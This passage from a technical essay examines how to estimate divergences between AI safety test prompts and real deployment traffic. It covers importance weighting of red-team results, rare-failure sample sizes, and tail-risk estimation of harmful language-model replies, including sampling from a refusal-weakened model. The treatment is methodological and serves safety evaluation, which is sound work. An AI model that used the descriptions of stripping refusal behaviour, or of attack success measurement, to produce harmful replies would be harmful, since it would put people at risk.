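| True value | 0.0082 | 2.40 | 9.2 |

The same data give KL estimates that differ by a factor of about five and order-2 Rényi estimates that differ by a factor of about 200. This calculation also assumes the developer already knows which requests form the slice.

### Nearest neighbours

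Nearest-neighbour estimators work on continuous data such as embeddings, and replace counts with distances. For each deployment prompt i, let ε_i be the distance to the nearest other deployment prompt and ν_i the distance to the nearest test prompt. If ν_i is much larger than ε_i, test prompts are sparse in that area and the density ratio is probably high. With embeddings of d dimensions, the estimate is

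(d/m) × Σ ln(ν_i/ε_i) + ln(n/(m − 1)),

where the sum runs over the m deployment prompts and n is the number of test prompts. One can also use the second- or third-nearest neighbour.

The method assumes that densities are nearly constant between a point and its nearest neighbour. In many dimensions that neighbour is usually far away, so the assumption fails. Zhao and Lai show that, for smooth densities on a bounded region, the bias shrinks at least as fast as (ln n/n)^(1/d), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of dimensions. They also show that no other estimator can do much better under the same conditions. For a million prompts and 100 dimensions, this factor is 0.89. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 10^100 prompts.

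If the densities can come arbitrarily close to zero, most of the bias comes from the tails, where neighbours are very far apart. The tails are also of greatest concern for a safety test. Zhao and Lai's analysis of random error also assumes a cap on the density ratio. Real prompts can include exact duplicates, and the zero distance between them makes the formula infinite or undefined.

### Classifiers

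Another approach is to train a classifier to tell deployment prompts from test prompts. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and p(x) is the true probability that prompt x comes from deployment, the density ratio is p(x)/(1 − p(x)). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over deployment prompts gives an estimate of KL.

When the probability p is near 1, a small error in p causes a large error in the ratio. For example, a p of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999, while 0.9999 gives 9,999. In the slice example, the classifier has 30 prompts from the slice, all from deployment. Even if it groups the slice correctly, these data show only that p is above about 0.905, so the ratio is above about 9.5. The true ratio is 10,000, but the data would fit a ratio of a billion equally well.

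*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of methods across the sciences, describes the same problem for methods that fit the ratio by least squares. Where the reference sample lacks cases that the target distribution has, the fit still gives a value, but only by extrapolation. The survey recommends separate calibration checks before using a classifier-like score as a density ratio. In the slice example, such a check would need test prompts from the slice, and the developer would have to draw about 10 million prompts to expect one.

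A classifier that does little better than chance is weak evidence that the two distributions are close. In the slice example, even the best classifier would be right only about 50.05% of the time, because the distributions differ on one deployment case in a thousand.

### Variational and neural estimators

Variational estimators search for a function that separates the two distributions. Donsker and Varadhan showed that, for every bounded function h,

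D(P||Q) ≥ E_P[h] − ln E_Q[e^h],

and that a good enough choice of h brings the right side arbitrarily close to the divergence. In practice, h is a neural network that a developer trains to maximise the right side, with averages over samples in place of the true expectations.

The inequality holds for the true expectations but can fail for sample averages, because rare test cases can dominate the average of e^h. Suppose h equals 20 on the slice and 0 elsewhere. If the test sample contains no slice cases, the estimated right side is 0.001 × 20 − ln 1 = 0.020 nats, more than twice the true divergence of 0.0082. The true right side is 0.020 − ln(1 + 10^−7 × (e^20 − 1)), or about −3.9 nats. Further training would make h larger on the slice and raise the estimate without limit.

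McAllester and Stratos use this weakness to give an informal version of their ln N result. They also correct an earlier analysis of MINE, a well-known neural estimator, in which the number of samples needed grew only polynomially. The proof misapplied a standard inequality, and the corrected requirement grows exponentially with the allowed range of h.

Birrell and colleagues extend the method to Rényi divergences. In the scaling used here, their formula is

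D_α(P||Q) = sup_h { (α/(α − 1)) ln E_P[e^((α−1)h)] − ln E_Q[e^(αh)] },

where "sup" means the highest value over all suitable functions h. The formula needs only averages over the two samples, so the developer doesn't have to estimate either density. Birrell and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, neural-network versions approach the true divergence as the samples and networks grow, and they test them numerically on systems with up to 5,000 dimensions. They find that some Rényi orders suffer less than KL from instability due to rare events.

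Convergence with unlimited data does not give a confidence limit for a particular sample. Birrell and colleagues also acknowledge that rare events remain a serious difficulty in high dimensions. They suggest using existing simulation techniques that produce rare events more often, which could help with a test distribution that the developer controls. Simulating real users, however, would require a good model of what they will ask.

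### Why high orders are harder

For orders above 1, a few cases with very high density ratios can determine most of the average. In the slice example, the order-2 divergence is 2.40 nats, but an estimate from 30,000 test prompts is almost never close to that value, even if the developer can calculate dP/dQ exactly for every case, as is sometimes possible when comparing two versions of a model. The sample usually contains no slice cases, and the estimate is then about −0.002 nats. About 0.3% of samples contain at least one slice case. A single slice case adds 10,000²/30,000, or about 3,333, to the average, which raises the estimate to 8.1 nats.

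Averaging over deployment cases works better here, because 30,000 deployment prompts contain about 30 from the slice. But if the density ratio varies widely, even deployment samples miss the cases that matter at high orders. Suppose that a feature x of a prompt has a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 in testing and 2 in deployment. The density ratio grows exponentially with x, and the cases that determine the order-α average lie around x = 2α:

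| Order | Divergence (nats) | Important values of x | Share of test cases above this value | Share of deployment cases above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 2 | around 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 4 | around 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 6 | around 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 32,000 |

A sample of 30,000 deployment prompts would typically contain only about one prompt above the important value for order 3.

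*On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences* (Skorski, 2017) shows that the number of deployment samples needed at any fixed order above 1 has no upper limit, even if the developer knows Q exactly. Suppose that P and Q are almost identical, except that one prompt has a probability of 10^−12 in testing and 10^−6 in deployment. This prompt adds P(x)²/Q(x) = 1 to the order-2 average, which would otherwise be about 1, so the divergence rises from about zero to about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The prompt appears about once in a million deployment cases. A prompt with a probability of 10^−20 in testing and 10^−10 in deployment would have the same effect, but would appear only about once in ten billion cases. KL would change by only about 0.00001 nats in the first example and far less in the second.

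Engineers who use Rényi divergences to detect attacks on computer networks often leave out very small probabilities in Q or round them up to keep the formula numerically stable. Skorski's result shows that these probabilities also determine how much data an accurate estimate needs. Rounding them up limits the density ratio, which makes the estimate more stable, but for a safety test it could remove the evidence that the test misses something.

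### Entropy can be easier at higher orders

The Rényi entropy of a single distribution behaves differently, and several papers in 2026 determined how many samples one needs to estimate it. If Q gives each of k cases the same probability, the divergence is D_α(P||Q) = ln k − H_α(P), where H_α is the entropy of order α. Estimating the entropy of P is therefore the same as estimating its divergence from a known, uniform Q.

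*Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026) settled how the sample size depends on the order when the order is a whole number or infinity. For fractional orders, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (Wang, 2026) determined how the sample size depends on the size of the list and the desired accuracy. *Optimal Rényi and Logarithmic Additive Functional Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026) then gave a single formula for all orders above 1. The table shows how the required sample grows with k at a fixed accuracy. Its values are for a million cases and omit constant factors.

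| Order | Growth | For k = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | k/ln k | 72,000 |
| 2 | 2√k | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3k^(2/3) | 30,000 |
| 2.5, or another fixed fractional order | k/ln k | 72,000 |
| ∞ | k ln k | 14 million |

Order 2 is easy to estimate because it depends on the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two random draws match. The developer can estimate that chance by counting matching pairs, without estimating each probability separately, and a sample of 2,000 contains about two million pairs. Order 3 works the same way with groups of three. Fractional orders can't be estimated by counting matches, so estimators have to approximate a fractional power with polynomials.

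At order infinity, the value depends only on the most likely case. Estimating it takes the largest sample because, among a million cases, an ordinary one may appear most often by chance. Adibi and Krysta prove the lower bound on sample size by making one randomly chosen case slightly more likely in an otherwise uniform distribution.

The advantage at order 2 depends on Q being close to uniform. The order-2 entropy uses P(x)², so very rare cases contribute almost nothing. The order-2 divergence uses P(x)²/Q(x), so a case that is rare in deployment can dominate if it is far rarer in testing. Skorski shows that when no probability in Q is much above or below 1/k, the number of samples needed still grows more slowly than k, as it does for entropy. Without this condition, the number of samples needed has no upper limit.

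### Density ratios without a cap

Some recent methods allow the density ratio to be unbounded, but they impose other conditions instead. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate a "relative" ratio, which is the density of deployment data divided by that of a mixture of deployment and test data. They then limit its highest values and convert it back to dP/dQ. An equal mixture caps the relative ratio at 2, as with the half-and-half test set described earlier.

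The conversion from relative ratio to density ratio is very sensitive at the top of the range. A relative ratio of 1.998 corresponds to a density ratio of 999, and 1.9998 to 9,999. With an equal mixture, the relative ratio is twice the classifier probability p, so the method has the same basic difficulty as a classifier.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method works under two assumptions. The relative ratio must satisfy a smoothness condition, and the average of (dP/dQ)^M under Q must be finite for some M above 2, which amounts to a finite Rényi divergence of order M. Their error bound for dP/dQ shrinks with more data only if M is above 4, so the result requires a finite divergence of higher order than most that a developer might want to estimate. The bound also covers only average error over test cases, which gives little weight to cases that the test rarely produces.

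Their review of other recent methods finds similar requirements. One method assumes that the ratio is smooth after its highest values are cut off. Another estimates the logarithm of the ratio but assumes that the ratio never falls below a positive constant. The standard theory for classifier-based methods typically assumes that the ratio follows a particular formula, such as an exponential.

Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, go further towards a confidence limit for KL. Their estimator's error approaches a normal distribution as the samples grow, so with a suitable estimate of its variance, the estimator could give an approximate upper limit. However, for D(P||Q), they require Q/P to lie between two known positive constants wherever deployment has data, and the lower constant again caps P/Q. They also assume that everything in the test could occur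 in deployment, which rules out a red-team set with prompts that no user would send.

The result also requires the ratio to have a smoothness greater than d/2, where smoothness is roughly the number of times the ratio can be differentiated. For embeddings with 100 dimensions, this means more than 50 derivatives. With less smoothness, the estimator still converges, but slowly. In 100 dimensions with a smoothness of 1, a million samples reduce the typical error by only about a quarter from its initial scale.

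### Embeddings and topic labels

The divergence for topic labels or embeddings is more practical to estimate than the divergence for full prompts, but by the data-processing inequality it can understate the prompt divergence and never exceed it. More data makes the estimate for labels more accurate but doesn't correct this understatement.

Suppose the rare slice belongs to a topic that makes up 5% of test prompts and about 5.1% of deployment prompts. The KL divergence between the topic labels is then about 0.00001 nats, more than 800 times smaller than the true value of 0.0082. Failures in the slice are 10,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, but the maximum divergence between labels is only 0.019 nats, which would cap the increase at a factor of 1.02.

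Finer labels would reveal more but make each count smaller. An embedding that loses no information about the prompts leaves the divergence unchanged, but estimating the divergence in hundreds of dimensions may be impossible. Using fewer dimensions makes estimation easier but may hide the difference between testing and deployment.

A reliable lower limit on the divergence between labels can still show that a test is unsuitable. An estimate without a confidence limit is weaker evidence, because random error or a poorly fitted network can make it too high.

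Topic labels also let the developer make estimation easier. If the developer draws equal numbers of test prompts from each of 1,000 topics, the label distribution in testing is uniform and known. Estimating the order-2 divergence between labels to a fixed accuracy then takes on the order of a hundred deployment prompts, ignoring constant factors, although the tiny tolerances needed for rare failures would require far more. This label divergence equals the divergence between the prompts only if, within each topic, users send the same mix of prompts as the test contains, and the labels provide no evidence about that.

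## Reweighting red-team results to deployment

Importance weighting estimates the deployment failure rate from red-team results. It multiplies each observed failure by its density ratio, which is the probability of that test case in deployment divided by its probability in testing, and averages over all test cases. Without these ratios, a developer who knows only the test failure rate and a divergence has to assume that failures are concentrated in the prompts that are more common in deployment. The divergences determine how many prompts importance weighting needs. For rare failures, a good red-team sample can require far fewer prompts than random deployment traffic would.

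### Weighting each failure

Some evaluations, such as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, apply the test failure rate directly to the expected number of queries without reweighting. In that paper's experiment, the model Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of replies, which would mean about 1.4 million such replies a day at ten million daily queries. If only 1 query in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest were harmless, the right figure would be about 1,400.

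Write r(x) for the density ratio dP/dQ at case x. The importance-weighted estimate from n test cases is

P̂(A) = (1/n) Σ r(x_i) 1_A(x_i),

where 1_A is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average it equals P(A), because E_Q[r × 1_A] = P(A). Suppose that 10,000 test prompts from the three-prompt example produce 2 failures on coding, 8 on homework and 10 on medicines. The unweighted rate is 0.20%. With ratios of 1, 0.5 and 3, the weighted total is 2 + 4 + 30 = 36, so the estimated deployment rate is 0.36%.

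### Variance and effective sample size

The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. Its variance is

(1/n) × (E_Q[r² × 1_A] − P(A)²).

Since 1_A is never above 1, the first term in the bracket is at most E_Q[r²], which is e^(D_2(P||Q)). For n prompts drawn directly from deployment, that term would be at most 1. In the worst case, then, n weighted prompts are worth only about n/e^(D_2) direct ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size, and usually calculate it from the ratios themselves:

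n_eff = (Σ r(x_i))² / Σ r(x_i)².

As n grows, the average of r tends to 1 and the average of r² tends to e^(D_2), so n_eff/n tends to e^(−D_2). *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves this for any pair of distributions with a finite order-2 divergence. For the three prompts, e^(D_2) is 1.5, so 30,000 test prompts give an effective sample size of 20,000. For sessions of ten independent prompts, e^(D_2) is 1.5^10, or about 58, so 30,000 sessions give an effective sample size of only 520.

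Describing each case by fewer features never lowers the effective sample size, by the data-processing inequality, so Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. The drawback for a safety test, as already noted for topic labels, is that the weights don't correct for any shift within a topic.

The effective sample size describes the worst case over all failure events, but the variance for one event depends only on the ratios for the cases that fail. If every failure in the example is on homework, where the ratio is 0.5, the variance is half that of direct sampling, and 30,000 test prompts give about the same precision as 60,000 sampled directly. Red-teaming is attractive here because it oversamples the cases that fail.

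### About e^KL prompts

A few enormous ratios can dominate the variance, so it can overstate the number of prompts required. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that in many cases the number is roughly e^(D(P||Q)), where D(P||Q) is the KL divergence. A much larger sample gives a small error for any event, while a much smaller one usually fails even to estimate the total probability of the deployment distribution, which is 1.

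Suppose log r is close to its average, D(P||Q), for nearly all deployment cases. These cases have a total probability near 1 in deployment and are about e^D times rarer in the test, so their total test probability is about e^(−D). We should therefore expect about one of them in every e^D test prompts.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that could describe sessions with 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present 50% of the time in testing and 70% in deployment. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests that reweighting needs about 3,700 test sessions. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50 either way, because the log ratio of deployment to test probability has a standard deviation of about 3.9 nats across sessions. The order-2 Rényi divergence is 14.8 nats, and exponentiating it gives about 2.8 million.

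Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives similar minimum sizes and proposes a second effective sample size for cases where the order-2 divergence is infinite. This effective sample size is n/e^K, where K is the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. The order-2 divergence is infinite for the earlier pair of normal distributions, with variances 1 in testing and 2 in deployment. The usual effective sample size, as a share of n, tends to zero as n grows, but the KL divergence of deployment from testing is only 0.153 nats.

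All these diagnostics can fail to detect a slice of deployment that the sample misses. In the earlier example of a rare slice, the true order-2 divergence is 2.40 nats, which gives 30,000 prompts an effective sample size of about 2,700. But the sample almost always misses the slice, and then every observed ratio is 0.999 and the formula gives an effective sample size of exactly 30,000.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result about the variance estimated from the sample. For any tolerance, there is a single sample size at which the estimate will probably fall below it for every P and Q, even though some pairs need far more data. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the result matters only in principle. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and requiring that average to be below a threshold such as 1%. They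 also give a counterexample to this check. As with the slice, if the heavy cases never appear in the sample, no weight is unusually large.

### Rare failures

Under the e^KL rule, an error of 0.001 counts as small. For the slice, e^0.0082 is barely above 1, so by this rule a modest sample is enough. But a sample of that size will usually give an estimated failure rate of zero when the true rate is 0.1%. For rare failures, the error has to be small relative to P(A). Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in a separate theorem that this requires about e^(D(P_A||Q)) test prompts, where P_A is the distribution of deployment cases that fail.

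In this example, one region of requests makes up 1/1,000 of traffic. The model fails on 5% of the prompts there and never elsewhere, so P(A) is 5 in 100,000. The table compares four ways of drawing test prompts, all in the proportions in which users send them.

| Test prompts come from | KL of all traffic from the test | KL of failures from the test | Prompts (e to that power) |
|---|---|---|---|
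| All deployment traffic | 0 | 9.90 | 20,000 |
| The region only | infinite | 3.00 | 20 |
| Half from each | 0.69 | 3.69 | 40 |
| Everything except the region | infinite | infinite | no number is enough |

These figures are rough minimums. Estimating the rate to within about 10% would take about 2,000 prompts from the region or 2 million from general traffic. The second row shows how much good red-teaming can reduce the number of prompts needed, since the failures are easy to find even though the KL divergence of all traffic is infinite. The calculation assumes that the region contains every failure, but a red team cannot know whether it does.

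A high success rate is not enough. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use an identity that splits the divergence in two:

D(P_A||Q) = ln(1/Q(A)) + D(P_A||Q_A),

where Q_A is the distribution of the failures found in testing. The first term falls as the red team succeeds more often, and the second grows as its failures differ from those that users meet. Suppose that 99% of deployment failures are wrong medical doses and 1% are exotic jailbreaks, while the red team finds them in the opposite proportions. If nine in ten of its prompts succeed, the divergence is 0.1 + 4.5 = 4.6 nats, and it needs about 100 prompts. A test that fails only once in 100 prompts, but with the right mix of failures, needs the same number.

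Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems leave a gap around the e^KL threshold, as wide as the typical variation in the log ratio. Beh and colleagues close it with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems in which the failure may become ever rarer while the sample size n changes. Let Y be a failure drawn at random from those that occur in deployment. The ratio P̂(A)/P(A) tends to 1 if and only if

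r(Y)/(n × P(A)) tends to 0

in probability. For direct sampling r is 1, so the expected number of observed failures, nP(A), must grow without limit. For a red-team sample, nearly every kind of deployment failure must be common enough in the test for n prompts to include it many times.

This condition depends on typical failures, whereas KL is an average that a few extreme failures can dominate. Suppose that 99% of deployment failures are of kinds that are 20 times more likely among deployment failures than in the test, and the other 1% are of kinds that are 10^400 times more likely. The KL divergence is then 12.2 nats, which suggests that about 190,000 prompts are needed. But a few thousand would usually give an estimate close to 99% of the true failure rate. They would miss the other 1% of failures, which matters if those failures are catastrophic.

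When engineers can calculate r exactly, importance sampling can estimate the probability of very rare events. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 runs per method to estimate a probability of 5 × 10^−203 for a simulated random system. They also warn that a badly chosen sampling distribution can do worse than direct sampling or give an infinite variance. For a normally distributed feature that causes failure above a high threshold, Beh and colleagues show that the best normal test distribution keeps the KL divergence of failures near 0.42 nats however rare failures become. But they conjecture that even with this distribution, importance sampling may converge more slowly than direct sampling once both have enough data, because the density ratios have heavy tails.

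### What real red-team sets lack

Importance weighting needs the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for every failure. People who write attacks cannot say how likely they were to write each one, so Q(x) is unknown, and estimating the ratio from samples is least reliable for the cases that matter most. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate needs a "probabilistic threat model" to have a clear meaning. Such a model specifies what counts as success, a distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and the attacker's resources and constraints. Many studies leave some of these unstated, so it is unclear what their rates estimate.

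An attack's measured success rate also depends on how testers combine attempts. If a model replies harmfully to a prompt 1% of the time, and testers count an attack as successful when any of 100 replies is harmful, the attack's success rate is 63%. Multiplying that rate by the prompt's share of traffic would overstate deployment failures 63-fold if each user asks only once.

Adaptive search creates another difficulty, because each prompt depends on the model's earlier replies. A program could record its probability of choosing each prompt given those replies. Weighting by that probability would still give the right average, as long as every step could reach every kind of failure. A search that narrows to one successful attack soon breaks this condition. Adaptive attacks can still be good evidence about a model without measuring its failure rate. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds 90%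 of the time against risky models and 10% against acceptable ones. If the suspected failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, one failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure.

Near-duplicate prompts reduce the information further. If 1,000 prompts consist of 20 attacks with 50 variants each, and the results for two variants of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average result is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5 times what it would be with 1,000 independent prompts. The set then gives as much information as about 39 independent prompts, before any loss from weighting.

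Finally, red-team sets leave out most ordinary traffic. Developers who know the ratios can detect this from the average weight. If all the prompts come from the region above, every weight is 1/1,000, so the average is 0.001 instead of 1. But developers often know the ratios only up to a constant, so they divide by the sum of the weights. Here, that would change the estimate from 5 in 100,000 to 5%, which is the failure rate inside the region.

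### The cost of covering ordinary traffic

Suppose the red team draws 1,000 independent prompts from the region, again in the proportions in which users send them, and finds 50 failures. The region contributes 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 5 in 100,000, to the deployment failure rate. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate within the region is about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the interval for its contribution is about 3.7 to 6.5 in 100,000.

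This does not bound the failure rate on the other 99.9% of traffic. To limit that traffic's contribution to 5 in 100,000 as well, the developer needs 0.999 × 3/n = 0.00005 by the rule of three, so n is about 60,000. All 60,000 prompts must come from ordinary traffic, and the model must not fail on any of them. With a 97.5% upper confidence limit for each part, the total deployment failure rate is below about 13 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Unlimited red-teaming inside the region could lower this bound only to about 10 in 100,000, because the uncertainty about ordinary traffic would remain.

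### Stratified sampling

The calculation above is a simple case of stratified sampling. The developer divides traffic into groups, or strata, tests each one separately and adds the results:

P̂(A) = Σ P(k) f_k,

where P(k) is the share of traffic in stratum k and f_k is the failure rate observed there. If the true rate in stratum k is g_k, the most precise design for a given total makes the number of prompts proportional to P(k) × √(g_k(1 − g_k)).

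Suppose ordinary traffic in the example fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The best design then takes about 6.5% of the prompts from the region, which is 65 times its share of traffic. The other 93.5% are ordinary prompts, although these fail 5,000 times less often. A developer who wants a precise estimate of the overall failure rate should therefore spend most of the budget on tests that will almost all pass.

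Stratification replaces the density ratio of each prompt with one number per stratum, its share of traffic, which a developer can estimate from logs. An error in that share causes a proportional error in the stratum's contribution. If the region holds 3/1,000 of traffic rather than the estimated 1/1,000, its contribution triples. Within each stratum, the test prompts must still match what users send. A red team that picks the hardest prompts in the region will find a rate higher than 5%, and multiplying it by 1/1,000 will overstate the contribution.

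### Mixing in real traffic

The earlier half-and-half test set capped the density ratio at 2. More generally, let a known share w of the test prompts be random draws from deployment, and let the rest come from a red-team distribution S:

Q = wP + (1 − w)S.

For every case, Q(x) is at least wP(x), so r(x) is at most 1/w and

D_∞(P||Q) ≤ ln(1/w).

The red team must not influence how the developer draws the deployment prompts. With w = 10%, the maximum divergence is at most 2.30 nats, so P(A) ≤ 10 Q(A).

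If no prompt fails, however, the red-team prompts add nothing to this guarantee. The rule of three gives Q(A) ≤ 3/n, so P(A) ≤ 3/(wn), the same limit that the wn deployment prompts would give alone. Red-team prompts improve the estimate when they find failures that the developer can weight. If half the prompts come from general traffic and half from the region, the ratio is 2 outside the region and about 1/500 inside it, so a failure outside counts about 1,000 times as much as one inside. Many lightly weighted failures give a much steadier estimate of the region's contribution than a few heavily weighted ones.

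### One sample for many environments

Developers may want failure rates for several groups of users, such as children, doctors and programmers. Wu and colleagues show when a single sample can be used for all of them. For m environments with distributions P_1, …, P_m, they define the χ²-radius V as the minimum, over test distributions Q, of the largest divergence χ²(P_i||Q). Since D_2 = ln(1 + χ²), the Q that minimises the largest χ²-divergence also minimises the largest order-2 Rényi divergence.

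Their theorem states that

n = O((1 + V) ln(m/δ)/ε²)

prompts are enough to estimate all m failure rates to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator draws prompts from the best Q and weights them separately for each environment. Plain averages could be vulnerable to a few large weights, so the evaluator splits the sample into blocks, averages within each and takes the median. The variance of one weighted result is at most 1 + V, so a large enough block is accurate with probability at least 7/8. The median goes wrong only if at least half of the blocks do, which becomes exponentially unlikely as their number grows.

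An equal mixture of the m environments has a radius of at most m, so in the worst case a shared sample needs as many prompts as testing each environment separately. Wu and colleagues prove that about m/ε² prompts are needed if no two environments have prompts in common. Overlap can reduce this number. Suppose that 1,000 groups of users each send a different half of the same list of requests, all equally often. Sampling test prompts uniformly from the list makes every ratio 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. Ignoring constants, the shared sample is about 500 times smaller than the total needed to test each group separately.

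The method can cover infinitely many environments. For example, suppose the data are sequences of k independent yes-or-no features that all have the same frequency. Each frequency from 0 to 1 gives a different environment, yet the number of prompts grows only slightly faster than √k.

When failures are rare, guaranteeing a fixed error ε takes many samples, because ε must be small. An accuracy of 5 in 10,000 makes 1/ε² equal to 4 million, before the other factors in the bound are included. Wu and colleagues' matching lower bound also requires a limit on the density ratios, because a rare subset of cases can make χ² very large while hardly affecting the average result. They assume that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution exactly, but developers usually lack this information about deployment.

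### Tail-risk experiments with a known sampling density

Developers can calculate the exact probability of a model's reply to a given prompt, because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) and these multiply to give the probability of the whole reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used these probabilities to estimate how often models give harmful replies to a fixed prompt. They sampled replies from an unsafe version of each model and weighted every harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

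To make the unsafe versions, they weakened the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They also mixed the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's, and had the unsafe model start some replies and the original finish them. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the prompts by minimising an estimate of the KL divergence of the original model's harmful replies from the sampling distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem for rare events uses the same quantity.

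Mixing the two models token by token caps the density ratio much less tightly than mixing whole test cases. If each token has a one-half chance of coming from the original model, the ratio for a 100-token reply could be as high as 2^100, or about 10^30. Choosing one of the models with equal probability for the whole reply would cap it at 2.

Angell and colleagues first tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They compared a single reply, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

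| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 1,000 weighted replies per request, their estimates mostly agreed with the rates among the 10,000 direct replies. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 replies.

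The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the direct sample of 10,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average, which makes it a noisy benchmark. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose direct sample contained no harmful replies. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, far too low to check with 10,000 replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates have no formal guarantee of accuracy. Its alternative method searches for distinct harmful replies and adds up their exact probabilities. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a guaranteed lower bound, but it gives no upper bound.

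These methods measure g(x), the probability of failure on a given prompt x. The deployment rate also depends on P(x), and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to elicit one. A precise estimate for one wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate across the wordings users choose.

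They then used the estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the paraphrases at random, both parts came from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test a shift from evaluation to deployment. They say that modelling ordinary users' prompts would be an extremely valuable next step. With a sample of real prompts, their method could remove much of the noise from random replies, but it could not find a dangerous kind of prompt that the sample lacked.

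## When the tested model differs from the deployed model

The bounds so far assume that users get the same model that the developer tested. But the developer may later fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), quantise it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory), give it another system prompt or change how it samples words. Any of these can change g(x), the probability of failure on a given prompt, in which case covariate shift no longer holds. The difference between the two models is easier to measure than the difference between test prompts and users' prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, so a developer with both versions can calculate the density ratio for any reply, which nobody can do for the prompts that users write.

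### Separating the prompts from the replies

The KL chain rule splits the divergence between whole conversations into a sum of one term for each user message and one for each reply. The developer can calculate the reply terms for any given conversation, but the rule averages them over deployment conversations, which may not exist yet.

One solution is to change the model first and then the prompts. Let Q* be the distribution that combines the test prompts with the deployed model's replies. Q* and Q have the same prompts, so D(Q*||Q) is an average over test prompts, which the developer has. From Q* to P only the prompts change, so covariate shift holds again and the earlier bounds apply.

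The system prompt counts as part of the input here. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained models under a safety system prompt, then tested them without it. They note that, for a fixed set of prompts and contexts, if the average KL divergence of replies is κ, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the unsafe rate to at most √(κ/2). But a small κ measured with the safety prompt does not limit how much the unsafe rate can change when that prompt is absent.

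A change in sampling settings can also make D(P||Q) infinite, even when the weights are identical. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has only one possible reply. If the developer tests this way and the deployed model samples at random, users can get replies that the test could never have produced. The ratios stay finite if the developer instead tests with full random sampling and deploys with "top-p" sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability. No token then becomes more than 1/0.95 times as likely.

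### Growth with length

Developers usually report KL per token, but a safety verdict applies to a whole reply or conversation. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. If the tested model fails 1 time in 10,000, a KL of 1 nat allows a deployment failure rate of up to 15.5%. Above about 0.0092 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens exceeds ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the KL bound allows the deployed model to fail every time.

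Common forms of quantisation go well past this point. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. For simple rounding to 4 bits, the median KL divergence was 0.108 nats per token, and the highest was 0.75. At the median rate, a reply passes 9.21 nats after about 85 tokens. (Felicio averages under the original model, so this is D(Q||P) if the compressed copy is the one deployed, but the two directions nearly agree for small changes.)

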